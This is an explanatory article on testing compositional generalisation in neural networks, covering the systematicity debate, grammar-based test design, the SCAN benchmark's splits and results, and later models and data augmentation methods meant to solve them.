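# Testing compositional generalisation in neural networks with SCAN and context-free grammar datasets

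## Compositional generalisation and how a grammar can test it

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly, after training that shows the parts and the rules for combining them. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, illustrate it with the invented verb "dax". A person who learns what the verb means can immediately understand "dax twice". Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can do the same. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, without any reference to parts or rules. Since 2018, researchers have often studied the question with small artificial languages. A grammar generates the sentences, a fixed procedure computes the right answer to each, and the researchers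 keep chosen combinations out of training to test the network on them afterwards.

### The principle of compositionality

The idea behind these tests comes from the study of meaning. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) adopts the linguist Barbara Partee's definition, by which what a complex expression means depends only on what its parts mean and on how the syntax puts them together. The way the parts are combined matters because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but different meanings.

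The logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form in 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets out. Take a syntactic operation F that builds a complex expression out of simpler ones e₁, …, eₖ, and let m assign a meaning to every expression. Then m is compositional if each such F has a partner G, an operation on meanings, for which

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

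Building a sentence and then interpreting it gives the same result as interpreting its parts and then combining their meanings. Interpretation is therefore a structure-preserving map, which mathematicians call a homomorphism.

On its own, the principle of compositionality excludes almost nothing. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that anyone free to choose the syntactic operations can make practically any assignment of meanings compositional. Wlodek Zadrozny reached a similar result in 1994 by instead replacing the meanings with new ones from which the originals can be recovered. Hupkes and colleagues point out a much simpler way to satisfy the principle, which is to treat every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. Janssen concludes in *Compositionality* that the principle is a methodological rule for designing a syntax and a semantics, and that observation cannot confirm or refute it.

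An artificial language avoids this difficulty because its designer stipulates the syntax and the meanings, so every new combination has one correct interpretation. It is still unclear how to apply the principle to a learner, since the principle concerns languages and doesn't describe what goes on inside their users.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Most of the debate has been about two properties of human language, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any encountered before. Systematicity means that someone who understands some expressions also understands others built from the same parts and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn used both properties to argue against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

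They soon set productivity aside. Nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences, so a connectionist can deny that the underlying capacity is unbounded. They argued instead from systematicity, which they thought nobody could plausibly deny. The argument runs as follows.

1. Language and thought are systematic. No native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but has no idea how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learnt English from an enormous phrase book could be in that position, because one can memorise any page of a phrase book without the others.
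2. This regularity needs an explanation, and the only one on offer is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, differently arranged, with each part contributing roughly the same meaning to both.
3. Connectionist representations have no such parts. If a network contains a node labelled X, nothing follows about the labels of its other nodes. The architecture therefore permits a mind that can represent "a stands in relation R to b" but cannot represent "b stands in relation R to a".
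4. So the architecture of the mind is not connectionist. A network could at most be the machinery on which a system of symbols runs.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt because it is an inference to the best explanation, and a better explanation would undo it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats large language models as a possible source of a better explanation. If they handle new sentences without composing meanings, systematic behaviour does not need composition. Researchers are still studying whether they do. The first premise may also be too strong. Kent Johnson asked in 2004 how far systematicity extends, and it is not obvious that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

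The third premise is about what an architecture guarantees, so it is hard to refute with a test score. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that some network, suitably trained, handles both sentences about John and the girl, but still object that the same architecture might just as well have learnt only one of them. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) apply this objection to modern benchmarks, which cite the 1988 argument about representations but measure behaviour. A network may pass such a benchmark by using a shortcut, or fail it despite having well-structured representations because some later stage does not use them.

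Robert Hadley, a computer scientist, made the dispute more testable by proposing to grade networks by how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences (*Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley, 1992). A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position where it appeared in training. For example, a network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to handle "Mary loves John". A strongly systematic network can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. Quasi-systematicity falls between the two. It extends weak systematicity to sentences with embedded clauses, provided that each word has appeared in the same position in some simple sentence. In Hadley's 1994 version of the scheme, strong systematicity also had to cover embedded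 clauses.

Hadley argues that people are strongly systematic. For example, a child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", although she has never heard "otter" used as a subject. Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, recall that his 1994 paper examined six neural networks of the time and judged that probably none was strongly systematic.

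### From a grammar to a test

A grammar lets the experimenter control exactly what is new to the network. A context-free grammar (CFG) has four components: a finite set N of category symbols, a finite set Σ of words, a start symbol S in N, and a finite set of rules of the form A → α, where A is a single category symbol and α is a string of symbols from N and Σ. A derivation starts with S and replaces category symbols according to the rules until only words remain. The grammar is "context-free" because a rule for A applies regardless of the symbols around A.

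A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for any one category sum to 1. The probability of a derivation tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees. A computer can then generate a dataset by choosing rules at random according to these probabilities.

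Here is a grammar of five rules for a language of bell signals. The right-hand column gives its interpretation function, the fixed procedure that computes the correct output for each input from the input's parts and structure. As in Montague's definition, each syntactic rule is paired with one operation on meanings. H stands for a high note and L for a low one.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| S → P then P | the output of the first P, followed by that of the second |
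| P → W | the output of W |
| P → W twice | the output of W, written two times |
| W → ping | H |
| W → dong | L |

One derivation is S ⇒ P then P ⇒ W twice then P ⇒ ping twice then P ⇒ ping twice then W ⇒ ping twice then dong. Interpretation starts from the words. "Ping" gives H, so "ping twice" gives HH. "Dong" gives L, so the whole sentence gives HHL. If P → W has probability 0.7, P → W twice has probability 0.3, and the two words are equally likely, the sentence has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0525.

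Each P can take four forms, so the language has sixteen sentences. A split divides them into training and test examples. If the experimenter holds out the combination "dong twice", the seven sentences that contain it form the test set and the other nine form the training set. Those nine still use all five rules, and "dong" alone and "ping twice" each appear on both sides of "then". A network that has learned the rules should output LLH for "dong twice then ping". The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose whole output is correct.

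A network might learn to treat "twice" as an instruction to add one H. It would get all nine training sentences right, because "twice" only ever follows "ping" there. On the test set it would write LH wherever the correct output is LL, and score zero. The nine sentences are compatible with both readings of "twice", and the designer's reading is correct only because the designer wrote the grammar. A low score on such a split is therefore evidence about which of several hypotheses consistent with the training data the network learnt. It need not mean that the network learnt that data badly.

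The same grammar can test productivity if we add the rule S → P then S, which makes the language infinite. The experimenter can then train a network on sentences with one or two occurrences of "then" and test it on sentences with five.

A random split would leave most of this untested. If four of the sixteen sentences were set aside at random, at least three of the seven with "dong twice" would stay in training, and they would rule out the "add one H" reading. Hadley found the same weakness in a real experiment. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences in their small language, and it assigned the correct meaning to 97% of the remaining 250. Any given noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training would omit the noun from that position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which would practically never happen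 in a random draw. Assuming that the choice was random, Hadley concluded that the 97% was evidence only of weak systematicity.

In *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, Li (2022) explains that a random split draws training and test items from the same distribution, while a systematic test uses items that have probability zero in the training distribution. No PCFG over the five bell rules could generate only the nine training sentences, because if "twice" and "dong" both have positive probability, so does "dong twice". The experimenter therefore has to filter it out by hand. Vegner and colleagues regard a similar hold-out in SCAN, Lake and Baroni's dataset of navigation commands, as an attempt to test strong systematicity without recursion.

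### The networks

Most of the benchmarks use a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that turns one sequence of tokens (words or other symbols) into another. Its encoder converts the input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and its decoder produces the output one token at a time.

In a recurrent network, the encoder reads one word at a time and keeps its memory in a single vector. The simplest version computes the new memory as hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the vector for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous memory, and W, U and b are learned weights. Every step rewrites the whole memory, so information about early words tends to fade. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) reduce this problem with gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory survives each step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with the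 same purpose.

A plain recurrent decoder receives the input only as the encoder's final vector. A decoder with attention can use the encoder's vectors for all the input words. Before producing each token, it takes a weighted average of these vectors, with new weights for each token. The Transformer uses attention instead of recurrence, and every layer updates each word's vector using the vectors of the other words. Attention alone ignores word order, so a Transformer usually receives separate information about positions, which can cause errors when test sequences are longer than any in training.

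### Nested arithmetic and lookup tables

Before SCAN, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) used arithmetic as its artificial language. The simplest expressions are the whole numbers from −10 to 10. Every longer expression consists of two shorter ones joined by "plus" or "minus" and enclosed in brackets. An expression's meaning is its value, so "(ten minus (five plus three))" means 2. The training set had 3,000 expressions for each length of one, two, four, five and seven numerals, and the test set included expressions with up to nine. Lengths three and six therefore tested new structures within the range of training lengths, while eight and nine tested productivity.

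Networks that received the bracketing as a tree had to judge which of two expressions was larger. Six of eight scored between 98% and 99%, and the other two stayed at chance. The task was harder for recurrent networks, which read the brackets as words and had to predict an expression's value. GRUs did this accurately, even for expressions longer than those in training, although their errors grew somewhat with length.

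The more interesting result is how the GRUs generalised to new expressions. One way to work out 8 − ((5 − 7) − 2) is to solve the inner brackets first, which gives −2, then −4, then 12. Another is to keep a running total from left to right while tracking the sign each bracket imposes, which gives 8, 3, 10, 12. The researchers trained small "diagnostic classifiers" to read these intermediate values from the network's memory, and the memory matched the running total better. The networks therefore used something close to a procedure that never computes the value of an inner bracket separately, which a test of outputs alone could not have revealed.

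Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, used an even simpler task. It composes lookup tables, which are arbitrary one-to-one maps from the eight 3-bit strings to themselves, so a network can only memorise them. Table g maps 001 to 110, and table c maps 110 to 111. The correct output for applying g and then c to 001 is therefore 110111, the intermediate result followed by the final one. Eight tables give 64 ordered pairs. The researchers trained small LSTM-based networks on the single tables and then on the pairs as well, withholding two of the eight inputs for each pair, which left 128 test items.

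They first showed that a solution exists. When they trained the memory layer directly to follow a hand-designed scheme, the network answered 96% of all items correctly, although it had learnt the contents of the tables from single-table examples alone. They then trained 50,000 networks without this help, from random starting weights and on inputs and outputs only. About 2% of them scored above 80% on the withheld items, and 0.75% scored above 90%. Control networks, for which they had scrambled the codes naming the tables in each pair, did not come close to these scores. Success seemed to depend less on the starting weights than on chance factors such as the order of the training examples. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn's third premise predicts, since the architecture permits the compositional solution but does little to favour it.

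The test was also fairly lenient, because the training data included every pair of tables with six of its eight inputs. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019), a follow-up with a modified architecture, reported separate scores for held-out inputs, held-out compositions and held-out tables.

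## SCAN: translating navigation commands into actions

Lake and Baroni set a stricter test than the lookup tables by withholding whole families of combinations. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" translates to WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, using a different split in each experiment.

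### The grammar and the interpretation function

SCAN has thirteen input words. Four are verbs ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump"), and the others are "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". There are six output symbols. WALK, LOOK, RUN and JUMP correspond to the verbs, while LTURN and RTURN stand for a quarter turn to the left or right. The following rules generate the same commands as Lake and Baroni's grammar, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

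- C → S | S and S | S after S
- S → V | V twice | V thrice
- V → U | M D | M opposite D | M around D
- M → U | turn
- D → left | right
- U → walk | look | run | jump

The grammar has no recursion, so the language is finite. V covers 34 phrases: the four bare verbs and the 30 combinations of five choices of M, two directions and three constructions. Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases of category S. A command is either one of these or two of them joined by one of two conjunctions, so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. Commands have up to nine words and translate into up to 48 actions.

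The interpretation function assigns exactly one action sequence to each command. In the table, u is any of the four verbs, and x and y are phrases. Commands with "right" work the same way, with RTURN in place of LTURN.

| Phrase | Output |
|---|---|
| turn left | LTURN |
| u left | LTURN, then the action for u |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN |
| u opposite left | LTURN LTURN, then the action for u |
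| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN |
| u around left | LTURN and the action for u, four times over |
| x twice, x thrice | the output of x, two or three times |
| x and y | the output of x, then that of y |
| x after y | the output of y, then that of x |

The top rule for the command "jump around left after walk twice" is C → S after S, with "jump around left" as x and "walk twice" as y. "Walk" gives WALK, so y gives WALK WALK. "Jump" gives JUMP, so x gives LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. Because "after" reverses the order, the full output is WALK WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. A network has to output the actions for the last two words first, and "around" turns a single jump into eight actions, so translating one word at a time from left to right can't produce the correct output.

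### The networks and the random split

Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of the sequence-to-sequence model. They used plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, with and without attention, and varied the number of layers, units per layer and amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training to discourage the network from depending on any one of them). They trained each configuration five times from different starting weights, showing it 100,000 examples each time, and averaged exact-match accuracy over the five runs. For each experiment, they reported results for the configuration that did best on it and for the one that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer and no attention. Reporting the best of 180 scores would, if anything, overstate the networks' ability, so poorly chosen settings are a less likely explanation for the low scores below.

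The first experiment used a random split, with 16,728 commands for training and 4,182 for testing. The best network scored 99.8%. Many LSTMs and GRUs did very well, but plain recurrent networks without attention scored below 2%, so networks needed either gates or attention to succeed.

The best overall network also performed well when trained on far fewer distinct commands. With 1% of the commands in training it scored about 5%, with 2% about 54%, and with 4% (some 840 commands) about 93%. This is impressive for a network that starts with no knowledge of the language, but even these small training sets repeat the phrases that make up the commands. There are only 102 phrases of category S, and most commands contain two of them, so each phrase appears about sixteen times in a training set of 840. For the 2% split, Lake and Baroni found that every such phrase in the test set also occurred in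 training, eight times on average.

Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, gives a typical test item, "look around left twice and jump right twice". The network has never seen this command, but it has seen both halves, alone and in combination with other phrases, so it only has to join two familiar outputs in the right order. Vegner and colleagues therefore suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity, in which every word appears only in positions it occupied in training.

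### Longer action sequences

The second experiment tested a form of productivity. Lake and Baroni trained the networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. (No command needs exactly 23.) Baroni's slides for a talk, *Compositional generalization in artificial neural networks and humans*, give an example. "Jump around left twice" takes 16 actions and "walk opposite right thrice" takes 9, so both are in the training set. Joining them with "and" makes a command that takes 25 actions, which is in the test set.

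A small GRU with attention scored highest on this test, at 20.8%. The network that performed best overall scored 13.8%. Nearly all the successes were on the shortest test sequences.

One possible cause is that the networks had learnt to stop too early. A decoder ends its output by producing an end marker, and no training sequence had more than 22 actions. Lake and Baroni tested this by supplying the correct length at test time, so that the decoder stopped at the right point. The small GRU's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but that of the best overall network rose only to 23.6%. Stopping at the wrong point therefore explained much of the GRU's failure but little of the other network's. Even with this help, the GRU's accuracy fell from about 96% on sequences of 24 actions to about 23% on those of 48.

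The length split also withholds a combination of words, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A phrase such as "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no training command can contain a verb with "around" and "thrice". Counting through the grammar shows that 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain such a phrase. Only the other 776, or 19.8%, consist entirely of phrases that occur in training, as Baroni's example does. A network could therefore come close to the best unaided score without handling the missing combination. The GRU scored 60.2% once it was told when to stop, so it must have handled the combination in many commands.

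Vegner and colleagues hold that the length split requires at least quasi-systematicity, Hadley's extension of weak systematicity to embedded clauses. SCAN has no embedded clauses, but they point out that a network could still use recursion internally. Quasi-systematicity matches the split only loosely, and the split is perhaps better described as a test of long outputs than of any level on Hadley's scale.

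### "Turn left" and "jump"

The third experiment is the closest to the "dax" example. Lake and Baroni chose one primitive command (a command that translates into a single action) and trained the network on it only in isolation, along with all the commands that did not contain it. They then tested the network on longer commands that contained the primitive. They did this once with "turn left" and once with "jump".

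The primitive itself made up about a tenth of all training presentations, to make sure that the networks learned it. In TensorFlow's version of the dataset, the "jump" training file has 14,670 lines but only 13,204 different commands, because the single-word command "jump" takes up 1,467 lines. The test sets have 7,706 commands for "jump" and 1,208 for "turn left".

The results were very different:

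| Primitive shown only in isolation | Best network | Best overall network |
|---|---|---|
| turn left | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| jump | 1.2% | 0.08% |

Lake and Baroni explain the difference by where each action appears in the training outputs. LTURN is the translation of "turn left", but it also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left" and "run around left". In the "turn left" training set, it appears in the outputs of 13,146 of the 19,701 other commands, so the decoder is often trained to produce it before, after and between other actions. JUMP, by contrast, appears only in the output of "jump", so the decoder is never trained to produce it alongside other actions.

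A network trained this way has no evidence against the hypothesis that "jump" means "write JUMP and stop". The bell language had the same kind of ambiguity, because its training sentences fit both "repeat the note" and "add one H". But the SCAN training data give much stronger clues to the right answer, since three other verbs behave identically in thousands of commands. A learner with a general category of verbs could place "jump" in it.

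The two primitives also differ in their input words. The test set for "turn left" has only 1,208 commands because "turn opposite left" and "turn around left" count as different phrases and stay in training. The network also sees "turn" in "turn right" and "left" in "walk left". Both words are therefore familiar from longer commands, and only seeing them side by side in a longer command is new, whereas "jump" appears in training only on its own. Because the primitives differ in both input and output, comparing them cannot separate how much each difference contributes to the gap of 89 points. But the 90.3% accuracy on "turn left" does not prove that the network learned a rule for using new primitives, since a network with such a rule should do about as well on "jump".

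The errors on "turn left" support the same conclusion. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni found it hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second, because the first contains the second. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, the network resembled someone with a large but incomplete phrase book.

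### What the network stored for "jump"

To see what had gone wrong, Lake and Baroni looked at the vectors the encoder uses to summarise commands. They compared these vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a network trained on "run" in all its combinations but on "jump" only in isolation, the nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" and "walk", with cosines of around 0.7. "Run twice" was similarly close to "look twice". One would expect these neighbours if the network had formed something like a category of verbs.

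"Jump" and "jump twice" had no neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.2, so the network had evidently not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, or "jump twice" with "run twice" and "walk twice". Training only rewards correct outputs, and the network could translate "jump" on its own perfectly without making its vector resemble any other. The analysis fits the view that the network lacked a category for "jump" to join, but this is a correlation and does not establish that bringing "jump" closer to "run" would have been enough to fix the test scores.

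Lake and Baroni added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set and tested the network on the remaining ones. Eight additional commands brought accuracy to about 15%, sixteen to about 70% and thirty-two to about 90%. A learner with the right rule would need none of these examples. But thirty-two is a tiny fraction of the 7,706 longer commands with "jump", so the network was not memorising commands one by one, and it needed less additional data than one might infer from its near-zero score on the original split.

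Networks with high overall accuracy still failed on some surprising commands. One network described in Baroni's slides had seen a small number of longer "jump" commands and could carry out "jump and run opposite right" but not "jump and run". The second command needs fewer actions and uses only words and constructions that the network had already seen. If the network had applied a single rule for "and", it should have been able to carry out both.

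### A new word in machine translation

Lake and Baroni finished with a small experiment outside SCAN to check whether the problem was specific to their artificial language. They trained a recurrent network to translate short English sentences into French, using about 10,000 sentence pairs that began with phrases such as "I am" and "he is". They added one pair containing an invented adjective, "I am daxy" and "je suis daxiste", and repeated it many times.

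They then tested "daxy" in eight new sentences, including "you are daxy", "he is not daxy" and "I am very daxy". The network had been trained extensively on these constructions with other adjectives, yet it translated only one of the eight correctly, "he is daxy". It did much better with "tired", which had appeared in many contexts in the training data.

Eight sentences with one invented word are too few to support a general claim about machine translation, and Lake and Baroni offered the trial only as a proof of concept. The result does repeat the pattern of the "jump" split in real language, where nobody designed the grammar to produce it. They also suggested that if a network has to see each new word in many contexts before it can use the word freely, this might partly explain why neural networks need so much training data.

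### The authors' conclusion and the matter of distributions

Lake and Baroni concluded that recurrent networks generalise well when the test commands differ only a little from those in training, because they can "mix and match" familiar stretches, but fail when the task requires a systematic rule. This would explain why the networks can translate well despite failing on "jump", since most new sentences in ordinary text resemble old ones closely enough for mixing and matching to work.

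Lake and Baroni anticipated an objection from machine learning. The usual theory guarantees generalisation only when training and test examples come from the same distribution. The length and "jump" splits deliberately violate this condition, so the networks' failure on them may result only from that mismatch. They replied that people generalise under these conditions, as the "dax" example is meant to show, and that a machine must do the same if it is to learn as efficiently as a person.

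When they made this reply, the evidence about people came mostly from intuition rather than experiments. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) taught 30 people a miniature language in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. One operation repeated the preceding colour three times, another alternated two colours, and a third reversed the order of the phrases on either side of it. As with "jump", one colour word appeared only on its own during study, but in every test instruction.

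After two demonstrations of each operation, the participants whose data the researchers kept got 84.3% of the test instructions exactly right. On instructions that combined several operations, they got 76.0% right. Recurrent networks of the kinds that had done best on SCAN never got more than 2.5% right when trained on the same fourteen study instructions.

The human participants had easier conditions than SCAN's in some respects. They learnt the operations one at a time and could look at the examples while answering. Five people missed too many attention checks, and some of the others didn't complete parts of the study phase. With no exclusions, accuracy on the single operations was 72.0%. The participants also had a lifetime of experience with language, while the networks started from random weights, although the researchers had chosen operations and word orders that do not translate easily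 into English. The comparison therefore supports the claim that people can generalise in this way, but it doesn't show why.

Nearly a quarter of the participants' errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle. In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues told people that one nonsense word meant red and asked what another meant, with only red and blue available. Eighteen of 22 answered with a single blue circle, although the examples didn't rule out a second word for red. People evidently bring strong expectations about how words behave to such tasks. These expectations sometimes mislead them, but mostly let them choose one of the many interpretations that a few examples allow.

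Learning theorists call such expectations inductive biases, and the review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) uses them to restate the objection about distributions. A network that makes few assumptions can interpolate between training examples, but the "jump" split requires it to extrapolate to a region where it has no examples. No learner can do that from the data alone, so success depends on its biases. This seems to merit more weight than the original objection, because it implies that the test measures something real. On this view, a score of 1.2% shows that the biases of these networks, under this training procedure, do not favour the rule that people would choose. It is much weaker evidence about what neural networks in general can represent or learn.

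Baroni concedes a further difficulty in his 2019 review. A learner who hears a word hundreds of times, always in isolation, could reasonably conclude that it does not combine with other words. "Hello" is such a word in English, and nobody infers that one can "hello twice". Because the training set showed "jump" only by itself, it may have supplied evidence for the wrong answer, and the repetition meant to make the word familiar would have strengthened that evidence. The objection does not apply to the length split or the strange errors on "turn left", but it weakens the inference from the paper's most famous number.

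Later work took up these doubts. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) treated the "jump" test as a matter of quickly learning a vector for a new word, and instead withheld combinations of familiar words from training. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) argued that SCAN does not always capture the generalisation it was meant to test. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) rebuilt the splits using a numerical measure of how much the combinations in the training and test data differ. The 1.2% result also depended on tuning, since Baroni reports an average of 12.5% for more carefully tuned recurrent networks. But *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) still found that Transformers trained directly on SCAN solve the random split and fail on longer sequences and new templates.

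## How SCAN was revised and solved by models trained from scratch

The networks may have scored near zero on "jump" because they lacked rules for combining words, or only because they lacked a useful vector for the new word. To separate these explanations, Loula, Baroni and Lake designed the splits in *Rearranging the Familiar* so that every word is common in training and only certain combinations are missing.

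### New combinations of familiar words

Each split withholds all commands containing one kind of phrase. The network was the two-layer LSTM that had performed best overall in Lake and Baroni's experiments.

| Withheld phrase | Related phrases in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% |
| any verb with "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% |
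| any verb with "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6% |
| any verb with "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5% |

The network could extend "around right" to a verb it had not seen with that phrase, but it could not work out the phrase's meaning from "around" and "right", despite plenty of evidence that "left" and "right" behave as mirror images throughout SCAN. Output length explains only part of the failure. "Opposite right" was easier than "around right", which takes more actions, but the network also failed on "run right" after learning the longer "run opposite right". Its errors were as odd as those on "turn left". It carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly, yet on "walk around right" alone it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn.

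Loula and colleagues then added commands containing "look around right" to the training set and tested the network on "jump around right". Adding all of the roughly 1,100 available commands brought accuracy close to 100%, so the network could learn the phrase with one verb and apply it to another. But, as with "jump", accuracy rose only gradually with the number of examples. It was about 70% with 64 commands and peaked with 512.

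The 2.5% on "around right" is better evidence of a missing rule than the 1.2% on "jump". Baroni's objection about words like "hello" does not apply, because "around" and "right" both combine freely with other words in training.

### SCAN in reverse

Bastings and colleagues noticed that a decoder can produce the correct SCAN actions without access to its earlier outputs. It only has to track its position in the command and count repetitions. To test this, they removed the connection that feeds each output token back into the decoder. A GRU with attention still scored 100% on the random split, and its accuracy on the "turn left" split rose from 59.1% to 90.8%.

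They then reversed the task in NACS, where the network reads the actions and writes a command. Several commands can be correct, because four left turns could come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the researchers accepted any command that translates back into the given actions. For these actions, the network must write "twice" if it has written "opposite" but not if it has written "around", so it needs to keep track of its own output. Cutting the connection now lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 51.2% on the random split and from 55.9% to 16.9% on "turn left". A network may therefore score well on SCAN with a simple strategy of translating the command piece by piece.

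Bastings and colleagues proposed NACS as a more realistic test, closer to machine translation. Their translation results only weakly support that claim. Cutting the connection lowered the BLEU score for English-to-French translation, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 32.1 to 30.2, a small loss compared with the one on NACS.

The simplified GRU did not solve the "jump" split, where it scored 0.7% and the full version scored 12.5%. But adding one longer command with "jump" to the training data raised its accuracy to 70.9%, and adding eight raised it to 99.0%. Lake and Baroni's network had reached only about 15% with eight. The full GRU also translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences into French correctly, compared with one in eight for Lake and Baroni's network. The main changes were attention, training on small batches of examples, and stopping when accuracy on a reserved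 part of the training data stopped improving, so some of the original failures were evidently due to the training set-up.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same learned filters to every window of a few neighbouring words, and each further layer covers a longer stretch of the sentence. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tried about 2,500 configurations of an existing convolutional model. The best average accuracies were 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right". Accuracy on the length split was near zero because the vectors that encode each word's position do not work beyond the lengths seen in training.

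The network scored 69%, and Dessì and Baroni found its errors spread evenly across the vocabulary. If it had learnt most of the rules and missed a few, the errors should have clustered around particular words, such as "thrice". The network carried out "jump left after walk" but left out the jump in "jump left after run", although the two commands need exactly the same rules. It had therefore not learnt the rules, though its success did not come from built-in answers either, since nobody had adapted the model to SCAN.

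### Separating word order from word meaning

Other researchers designed networks with SCAN's difficulties in mind. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, gave each input word two vectors. The meaning vector mⱼ depends only on the word itself. The syntax vector hⱼ comes from two LSTMs, one reading the words before position j and the other reading the words after it. To produce the i-th action, the decoder uses the syntax vectors to compute attention weights αᵢⱼ, and then chooses the action from the weighted average of the meanings alone:

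dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ mⱼ.

Word order can thus affect which word the decoder translates next, but not how it translates that word. The syntax vector for the first position is the same in "jump twice" as in "walk twice", because neither LSTM has read the word at that position. If the decoder attends to that position twice in "jump twice", it will write JUMP JUMP. The vector for "twice" can still differ between the two commands, because one LSTM has already read the verb.

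Over 25 runs on the "jump" split, the median accuracy was 91.0% and the mean was 78.4%. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly. When the researchers let the meaning vectors also depend on the surrounding words, the mean fell to 42.3%, which supports their explanation of why the design works.

The design does not specify that "jump" is a verb, and the network has to learn the order of the actions. But the design does assume that a word's translation never depends on its neighbours. This assumption holds for SCAN by construction but fails for ordinary ambiguous words such as "bank". The network scored 15.2% on the length split, no better than earlier recurrent networks.

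### Making the verbs interchangeable

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020), built in a stronger assumption. Let g replace every verb in a command with the next one in the cycle walk → look → run → jump → walk, and every action in an output with the next one in the corresponding cycle. A function f is equivariant if

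f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every command x, and likewise for repeated applications of g. Swapping the verbs and then translating gives the same result as translating and then swapping the actions. Gordon and colleagues constructed each layer of their network so that this holds whatever the weights are. If the network translates "run twice" as RUN RUN, it has to translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP.

This guarantee covers the entire "jump" test set. A SCAN command contains at most two of the four verbs, and the cycle produces four versions of it. Each verb position holds "jump" in exactly one version, so at least two versions do not contain "jump" and are in the training set. An equivariant network that gets every training command right must therefore get every test command right.

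*Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) notes that the network achieved high accuracies on the splits that test systematicity. But the "jump" split tests whether the learner can infer that "jump" belongs with the other verbs, and the designers supplied that fact. The result shows that a neural network can respect such a symmetry exactly, though it is no evidence that a network would discover it.

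For "around right", the corresponding symmetry swaps "left" and "right", but it guarantees less generalisation. A command that contains both "around left" and "around right" still contains "around right" after the swap, so its mirror image is missing from training too. White and Cotterell's network links each action to exactly one input word, which lets it generalise from one training command to many more new ones. It outperformed the earlier equivariant network on every split.

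### Rewriting the training data

Researchers can also supply an assumption by changing the data instead of the network. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) introduced GECA, a procedure that finds fragments occurring in the same context and swaps them in other examples. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat daxed", it generates "the wug daxed". A fragment can have gaps and span both the input and the output. Since "walk" with WALK and "jump" with JUMP are both complete training examples, GECA treats the two pairs as interchangeable and puts "jump" into longer commands that contained "walk".

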